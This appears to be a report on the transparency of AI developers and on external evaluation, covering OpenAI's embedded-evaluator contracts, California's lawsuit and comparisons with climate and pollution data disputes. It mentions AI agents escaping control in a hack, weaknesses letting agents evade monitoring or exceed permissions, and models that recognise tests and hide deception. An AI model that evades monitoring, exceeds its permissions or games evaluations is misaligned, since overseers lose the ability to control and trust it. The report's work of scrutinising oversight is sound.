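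In a commentary on the dismissals, thezvi wrote that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, and he attributed this to the company's track record. He quoted a former employee, Girish Sastry, who accused OpenAI of repeatedly giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. These outsiders were mostly judging OpenAI by its past, and they knew little about the case itself. People who speak out on such a matter are also unlikely to be typical of outsiders in general.

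OpenAI tried to reassure people by saying it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. The researchers had asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. But thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, so the statement was no evidence of sincerity.

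Employees have more at stake than outsiders. Someone at OpenAI who is 90% sure that the company has told the truth may still decide that a frank conversation with METR is not worth a 10% chance of losing a job. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the week before. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and none of the published accounts says how many employees changed their behaviour. But the fear would make sense even if OpenAI's account were entirely accurate, because employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it.

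This matters for reviews like METR's. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped it understand how the company had put the records together. At Anthropic, it wanted interviews to find out whether the company had given it false answers. Interviews are a useful check only if employees feel free to contradict their employer. If employees become more guarded, METR can receive the same documents and still learn less.

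OpenAI could reduce the fear without revealing anything private about the three. It could set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as their letter asked. It could also let an independent lawyer read the investigation file and state whether it supports the reasons given. Outsiders would have to trust the lawyer, but would no longer have to choose between accounts that neither side has publicly documented.

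### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was running its tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The state is asking the court to order changes to the company's practices and impose penalties.

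Non-disclosure is part of the state's case. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the full extent of the violations and of the future risk is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". Bonta thus accuses OpenAI of both withholding information and misleading the public, and proving the first would not prove the second. His office also said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

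OpenAI had given the state some information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company itself disclosed more than 80 occasions when it had lost control of agents during testing. The state's claims are allegations, and these incidents were not confirmed cyberattacks. A company that expects to be sued has reason to be careful about what it tells a prosecutor, so unanswered questions are weaker evidence of a hidden problem here than they would be in a routine safety review.

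OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour, and mentioned the detailed technical and independent reports it had published. The METR and Redwood report supports that defence on the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't address the state's complaint about the extent of the problem, because OpenAI and the researchers had agreed to leave out the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

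## Terms for evaluators working inside AI companies

METR and Redwood Research had to negotiate for records while they were already investigating the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, about two weeks after the two groups published their findings, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. The agreements OpenAI announced in November give evaluators better terms than they had before, but not the access its chief executive promised.

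### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to control the pace of development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Reuters, he said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", but that companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

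The case for embedding evaluators starts from a weakness in earlier outside testing, in which testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies also use models internally long before releasing them, and the danger depends partly on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model is running. An outsider with only the finished model cannot check any of this.

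On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports. The accord is voluntary and does not specify how to conduct these reviews, so a company could claim to have kept this promise while giving an evaluator far less access than Altman had pledged.

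### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose members test AI systems, published an open letter on 18 September. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions.

The first is independence. An AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the evaluator's findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest. Under the letter's terms, each company should also embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

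The letter says evaluators should be able to publish their methods and findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under. It would let companies redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. It also says evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board, be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and have secure funding even if they reach unflattering conclusions.

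The last condition is that evaluators have access equivalent to highly privileged employees. They would use the same systems, data and offices as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and could talk to relevant employees one-to-one. Companies could still withhold customers' sensitive data. This standard is much more precise than Altman's phrase, because a new marketing recruit and a senior safety researcher are both employees but can see very different information.

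### The AEF-1 standard

The letter refers to AEF-1, a more detailed standard that the forum had already published. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and includes questions about the conditions under which the evaluator worked and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Evaluators adopt it voluntarily and publish their answers. Evaluators who worked under poor conditions can still use AEF-1 to disclose them.

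The standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help with dangerous biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release. It disclosed that it had received only four and had reduced the scope of its assessment. The standard did not get SecureBio more time, but readers can use it to judge how hurried the test was. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

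The AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the company they are testing owns part of their organisation, and it includes a check on their employment. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these provisions leave large gaps. He says the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, and that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also criticises its treatment of family and friends, and says that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

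He illustrates the problem with an invented evaluator who used to work at an AI company and gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. Their father has invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

Evaluators could close some of these gaps by answering more questions, but it would be hard to find people with no connections. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

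Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. As long as the company decides whom to invite back, evaluators have a reason to go easy on it, and a disclosure form can't remove that reason.

### Negotiating over publication and trade secrets

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

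Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, so the description may still fit some of them. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while establishing a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, though this would not rule out removing passages.

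The companies worried that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. One proposed precaution was for company employees to watch evaluators as they worked. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

These precautions have drawbacks. An employee may be less frank with an evaluator if a colleague is listening. A ban on working for two companies at once would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but it could do a lot if it applied to whole organisations, because only a few dozen organisations do this work. METR, for example, has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

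A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. One example is the estimate of computing power that Anthropic redacted from its 2025 sabotage report. Companies that are allowed to redact trade secrets will therefore sometimes remove evidence that readers need, even if they apply the rule honestly.

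### Anthropic's first choice

In mid-September, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said it was still working out the details of what the evaluators could see and how they would report their findings, and Reuters reported no settled terms in October. NPR describes the planned access as similar to an employee's.

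Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, under which it promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. The evaluators' letter says that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict, according to NPR. As Faculty's parent company, Accenture has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy, though Faculty may well do honest work.

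Under its policy for new firms, Anthropic could claim the right to approve reports by Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, if it counts Faculty as new. That would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement about editorial control.

### First results from inside OpenAI

On 22 October, METR and Redwood published the first findings from embedded work at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they came from a pilot that predated the pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, each organisation sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises.

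They found several new weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The findings are good evidence that embedded outsiders can find faults a company's own staff have missed.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

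### The four November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it said would support its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise that assessors would see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed.

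Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

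Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour.

Transluce's terms in the table come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The other terms come mainly from OpenAI's and Apollo's statements, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. "Not stated" means these sources do not give the term.

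| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Four months | Not stated | Six weeks from early December | Not stated |
| Payment | Not stated | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Not stated |
| Material seen | Selected models, including unfinished versions, with code, training data and monitoring records | Versions of the model from one training run, with transcripts and monitoring records | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | The internal workings of models, with monitoring of training runs |
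| Who approves the evaluator's staff | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Who decides on further access | OpenAI can withhold material on agreed grounds | Not stated | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
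| Results the evaluator may not publish | What employees say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Not stated | Anything about models used only inside OpenAI | Not stated |
| Who receives the full version | Not stated | Not stated | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Not stated, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Right to disclose conditions | Can explain the effect of redactions and report refusals to confirm what employees said | Not stated | Can report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions | Not stated |

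METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that its general policy is to accept no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it free use of their models. METR has said that this free use gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with those companies.

Goodfire's agreement looks least like an independent assessment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought it seemed a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that Goodfire rejected an OpenAI offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values being a separate company. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but that is different from checking a claim on the public's behalf.

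Under the restriction on interviews, if an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant, though perhaps not exactly what.

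The engineer also has to reach Apollo. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, few employees are likely to want that conversation.

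### A finding that only the committee sees

Transluce's terms let it give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee but not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The following invented example shows how this could affect a report.

Suppose OpenAI has a test for how often a model deceives users. On a released model, the test finds deception in 2% of conversations, and Transluce's own methods find it in 3%. On a newer, internal-only model, the test again finds 2%, but Transluce finds 15%, because the model has learned to recognise OpenAI's test. Transluce tells the committee that the test no longer works on the newest model. It reports publicly that the test was roughly accurate for the released model.

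Every sentence in the public report would be true, and a reader could conclude that the test worked on the released model. The reader would also know from Transluce's announcement that Transluce had access to at least one internal-only model and that the committee would receive whatever Transluce found. But the reader could not conclude that OpenAI's test works in general, or tell whether the committee had received reassuring or alarming results. The restriction covers both kinds of results, so the newer model's absence from the public report is not evidence of either.

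Transluce may also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce mentions this right when discussing redactions, and it is unclear whether the right also covers the ban on results about internal models. If it does, even a brief statement could reveal a lot. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious problem in the internal model, and that Transluce would include such a statement in 80% of cases with a problem and 20% of cases without one. In 100 such evaluations, the statement would appear in 16 of the 20 with a problem and 16 of the 80 without. Seeing it should raise the reader's estimate to 50%, and not seeing it should lower it to about 6%.

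OpenAI could reasonably object that this defeats the purpose of the restriction. Transluce could avoid the objection by including the same statement whatever it found, but then readers would learn nothing about the model from it.

The committee can still act on a finding the public never sees. It oversees OpenAI on behalf of the foundation's board, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly. It might get the test replaced before anyone outside the company uses the new model, but the public would have to trust it to do so. The restriction also applies when a company is already using a model it has not yet released, the stage Apollo gave as a reason for embedding evaluators.

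### Better contracts, but not the promised access

The strongest argument that the November agreements are a real advance comes from comparing them with OpenAI's earlier terms. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. Transluce now has editorial control, except for the redactions and the ban on internal results, and can report each request that OpenAI turned down.

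This right to disclose conditions lets readers infer more from a report. Under the pilot's terms, a summary that mentioned no redactions could still have had many. If Transluce's report lists no refusals, a reader who trusts Transluce can conclude that there were no important ones. Because the right is in the contract, Transluce also doesn't need OpenAI's permission to criticise the access it received.

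OpenAI also agreed not to withhold material from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, because OpenAI may still withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and Apollo may be unable to tell whether the stated reason is the real one. If Apollo could tell that it was not, it would have grounds to complain. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, thought the partners were credible, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to sign.

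He also concluded that they do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access. The best evidence is Transluce's own announcement, which describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce had little reason to understate what it had negotiated. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as "deep" and said it covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, which can be true even if the access falls short of an employee's.

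Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An evaluator who cannot follow staff discussions may never learn which documents to request.

METR's agreement is also narrower than METR wanted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI said the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones objected, too, that OpenAI had given each assessor different terms. Some variation makes sense because their tasks differ, but it makes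 their reports harder to compare. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

Transluce's agreement does well by the standards of the evaluators' letter on payment and access to the board, but worse on redaction. OpenAI can request cuts to any "non-public information", which could cover most of what an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce's announcement also doesn't mention protection against retaliation. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, and two of his colleagues had signed the letter in a personal capacity eight weeks before the announcement. They presumably accepted weaker terms because they could not otherwise have worked inside OpenAI.

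Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement for outside evaluation would change this. OpenAI chose the four organisations and need not invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but had not settled the details when they announced the pilot. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating for better access.

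OpenAI said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. He has a grievance against OpenAI, but he also worked closely with outside evaluators.

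Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI should end around mid-January 2027. Its report will be an early chance to see how often OpenAI refuses an embedded evaluator's requests, and whether the refusals affect the evaluator's conclusions.

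## Which disclosure practices restored confidence

Transluce's report will test the newest contracts. The older cases already give some idea of which disclosures changed anyone's mind.

| Case | What the claimant withheld | Stated reason | Has anyone shown manipulation? | Later disclosure | Whom it persuaded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climatic Research Unit | Station data, station list and program | Agreements with weather services | Not in the temperature series, though one 1999 graph was misleading | The list in 2007, a program in 2009 and nearly all the data in 2011 | Richard Muller, who redid the work, but few committed critics |
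| FrontierMath | OpenAI's funding and its access to answers | A contract with OpenAI | No | The terms, and scores on held-out problems | Journalists and researchers, who kept using the scores |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model card, for the first weeks | The release was experimental | No | A short card, then a fuller one | Not the 60 parliamentarians who complained that August |
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Some passages | They could help competitors or people planning misuse | No | The full text, to METR | METR, which agreed that the risk was low |
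| Hugging Face attack | Most of the agents' transcripts, at first | Compiling them would take much longer | No, though California alleges that OpenAI misled the public | About 1,300 transcripts, to three researchers | The researchers, on how complete the records were, but not California's attorney general |
| Mythos 5.1 | Access before release, from the UK institute | None from Anthropic | No | A White House request, through the press | Nobody, on the published accounts |

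Nobody has shown that the claimant in any of these cases altered or invented the evidence it withheld. Most of the stated reasons for withholding it were at least partly true. Some weather services did restrict their data, and some of the passages Anthropic removed could have helped a competitor. Disclosure mainly persuaded people who examined the evidence themselves. It could also come too late to matter much to critics. By the time the University of East Anglia released its station data, McIntyre was already fighting another refusal, over tree rings. Nobody seems to have surveyed the public about any of these disclosures, so the last column covers only people who made their views known.

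When a climate scientist refused access, readers still had another way to check the main result, which they usually don't have when an AI developer refuses. The Russell team could rebuild the temperature curve in a few days because the thermometer readings were in public archives. Rebuilding a closed AI model would require the company's training data, methods and computing power, and would still produce a different model.

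Unlike a temperature reading from 1965, AI claims also go out of date, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Repeating a company's own test is also difficult. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, says that replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain. The model may also answer the same question differently on different runs.

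Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, a difficulty climate scientists do not face with thermometers, which read the same during an audit. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in every test and act otherwise once in use.

### Publishing the numbers

Publishing data and code lets anyone check the work, including people the claimant would not have invited. A programmer with no connection to the Climatic Research Unit found a bug in the published code within weeks. Readers can confirm that a result follows from the published data, but not that the data are genuine. Publication can also harm other people, such as patients whose records are in the files.

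On 22 November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well OpenAI's models had predicted text since GPT-3.5. AI developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki wrote that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

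Developers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its log-perplexity depends on the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. A newer model had reached about 0.76, or 47%, when it began to produce what Pachocki called groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expected further big changes at around 0.68 to 0.70, and proposed that developers agree not to go below certain scores until they could monitor their models better.

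People who follow AI safety welcomed the figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing them despite a real disadvantage to itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which depends on OpenAI for model access, called perplexity a natural measure to track and hoped other companies would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has often criticised OpenAI, pointed out that it had disclosed more than Anthropic.

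The perplexity measure also drew doubts. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work after the initial training, which perplexity does not capture. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worried that the graph's shape came from OpenAI's method of measurement. Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

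Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because their models may split text into different tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,200-byte file equally well, with −ln *p* values that total 360 for each. If one model splits the file into 400 tokens and the other into 300, their scores are 0.9 and 1.2, and the second looks much worse. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives both a score of 0.3. Microsoft avoided this problem because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data. Within days it reported a score of 0.819 for one of its own models, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

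Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because the test text is a snapshot of the company's internal code. Microsoft's result shows that another company could use the same test, but not whether OpenAI reported its own scores correctly. The proposed limits would need a stronger check. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal did not specify which safety milestone developers would have to reach, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

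The release did make it harder for other developers to justify keeping such figures secret. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the numbers could not be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI had published them. If he is right, refusing to publish them should now count more heavily against a developer. Anthropic had a possible excuse, because it had recently sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz thought securities law might make it risky for the company to publish such a graph before its post-listing quiet period ended on 14 December. The excuse would no longer apply after that date, so it is easier to test than most.

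### Sceptics and secret questions

A sceptic's re-analysis is convincing because the sceptic would have been glad to find a mistake. When Berkeley Earth confirmed the warming trend, readers could rule out that friendly reviewers had gone easy on the climatologists. But a re-analysis persuades only people who still see the sceptic as one of their own afterwards, and Richard Muller, who led Berkeley Earth, lost some of them when he announced his results. Re-analysis is also expensive, and a claimant with exclusive control of the evidence can refuse sceptics access.

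Held-out questions take fewer resources. They can show that a model did not get its score by memorizing answers, as FrontierMath's held-out set does, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

Keeping test questions secret also cannot show that the test supports the claim a company bases on it. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggests asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI reasoning.

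### The Six Cities re-analysis

Some evidence needs to be checked even though it is too sensitive to publish. In 1993 Douglas Dockery, Arden Pope and colleagues published a study that had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After accounting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A 1995 study of American Cancer Society records on more than half a million people found a similar pattern. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied heavily on both studies when it set its first limits on fine airborne particles in 1997.

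The limits were expensive for industry. Companies and members of Congress demanded the data, but the Harvard team refused because it had promised participants confidentiality. Removing names might not have protected them, because in a small town, someone who knew a person's age and date of death could probably identify that person.

Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent re-analysis instead. The institute was well placed to do this because it is funded by both the EPA and the car industry, which were on opposite sides of many disputes about pollution. The institute appointed a panel of experts, which selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, so neither the Harvard researchers nor their critics picked the analysts.

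Krewski's team had access to the individual records from both studies. It first checked samples of the computer files against original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the published calculations. The team found that a programming mistake in the Six Cities study had dropped about 1% of the follow-up time. Correcting the data raised the excess death rate in the most polluted city only slightly, from 26% to 28%.

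The team then tried other statistical models and added factors the original researchers had not considered. The link between particles and deaths remained, though it was stronger among people with less education. In the cancer society data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, and including it weakened the link with particles. The institute published these findings in 2000, giving readers more reason to believe the association was real but also some new reasons to doubt that fine particles alone explained it.

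This probably restored the confidence of many scientists and regulators, but it did not end the demands for the data. In 1998, Senator Richard Shelby had secured a law that opened some federally funded research data to public requests. In 2013, the House science committee, under Lamar Smith, subpoenaed the EPA for the data from both studies. From Smith's point of view, the public had to take the report by Krewski's team on trust too, because the team had seen records that the public still could not see.

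Giving a critic direct access to the data did not settle the argument either. James Enstrom, an epidemiologist who had long disputed the link between fine particles and deaths, obtained the cancer society data and reported in 2017 that he found no significant association. Pope, Krewski and others replied that he had used a shorter follow-up and a less suitable set of pollution measurements. The dispute was at least about specific choices that other epidemiologists could assess.

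Studies of other populations eventually made the original records less important. In 2017, for example, Qian Di and colleagues found a similar association among more than 60 million Americans in the Medicare health programme. A confidential re-analysis cannot provide this kind of evidence because it uses the same participants, so any bias in how the first team chose them remains. The Six Cities re-analysis also took about three years, and an AI company might release several models in that time.

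### What reviewers of AI models can confirm

The closest equivalent in AI to the Six Cities re-analysis is a review like METR's of Anthropic's sabotage report. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three ways to confirm a developer's work. Assessors can rerun the tests, which may reveal mistakes in how the developer ran them. They can read the methods and judge whether the tests measure the right thing. They can also examine the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe.

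The last two methods require the company to share fewer secrets, but they can miss mistakes that only appear when someone runs the test. Suppose a developer says it tested a model 1,000 times with its filters off, but a fault left the filters on in half the runs. A reviewer who read only the plan would approve it, but one who reran the test might find that the model refused far less often than the developer had reported. The forum also points out that documents describe how a company meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. The forum is a developers' group with an interest in keeping outside assessment optional, so its list of these limitations is more believable.

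Attestation is the quickest of these practices and requires the most trust from readers. When a company attests to something itself, as Apollo's contract allows OpenAI to do with information from interviews, readers get a formal statement they can hold the company to, but no outside check. An attestation from an outsider who has seen the evidence is worth more, to the extent that readers trust the outsider.

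Disclosing the conditions under which checks took place shows readers how much weight to give those checks, as METR's account of its late and incomplete transcripts did, but it does not verify any claim about a model. It burdens a company very little unless the company has imposed conditions it would rather not explain. It is also the hardest of these practices to refuse on security grounds, since a statement such as "we asked for the training records and the company said no" reveals nothing about what is in the records.

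### Grades for access and assurance

Readers could judge outside checks more easily if evaluators described them in the same way. Two papers from January 2026 propose scales for this. Charnock and colleagues grade how much access testers get, from AL1 to AL3, while Brundage and colleagues use AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | What it involves | Suggested use |
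| --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Testers send queries, read the answers and receive minimal information about the model | Minor updates and models with low risk |
| AL2 | Testers also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities behind its answers, and receive substantial information | Models that are much more capable than earlier ones |
| AL3 | Testers have full access to the model's internals, can train it further and receive comprehensive information | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test results |
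| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company says | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Auditors take progressively less for granted, and at AAL-4 can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

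Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester with AL1 access who asks 500 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing it. A tester with AL2 access, who can see the model's probabilities, could find the same risk after a few queries if they know which answer to look for.

Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to the EU Code of Practice, which asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. A shared scale would make it harder for a company to present a few days of queries as a thorough external test. Charnock and colleagues note, for instance, that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

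A high access level does not guarantee a high assurance level. A tester with AL3 access could examine every part of a model and still not know whether it was the one the company intended to release, or whether staff had ignored warnings about it. Assurance levels cover such questions because they apply to the whole organisation. The highest assurance level would matter most when manipulation is suspected, but nobody can provide it yet, so even an excellent audit today has to assume some honesty on the company's part.

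### Access is not evidence

Shortly after Anthropic and OpenAI made their September pledges, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examined how to ensure that giving evaluators access produces useful results. Companies' announcements tend to obscure the distinction in its title. A company can truthfully say that outsiders had access to its model even if they ran poor tests, asked the wrong question or found something they could not publish.

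Testing is still unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results vary more as researchers move from testing a single model to testing a system or several agents together. More access would help with these problems but not solve them.

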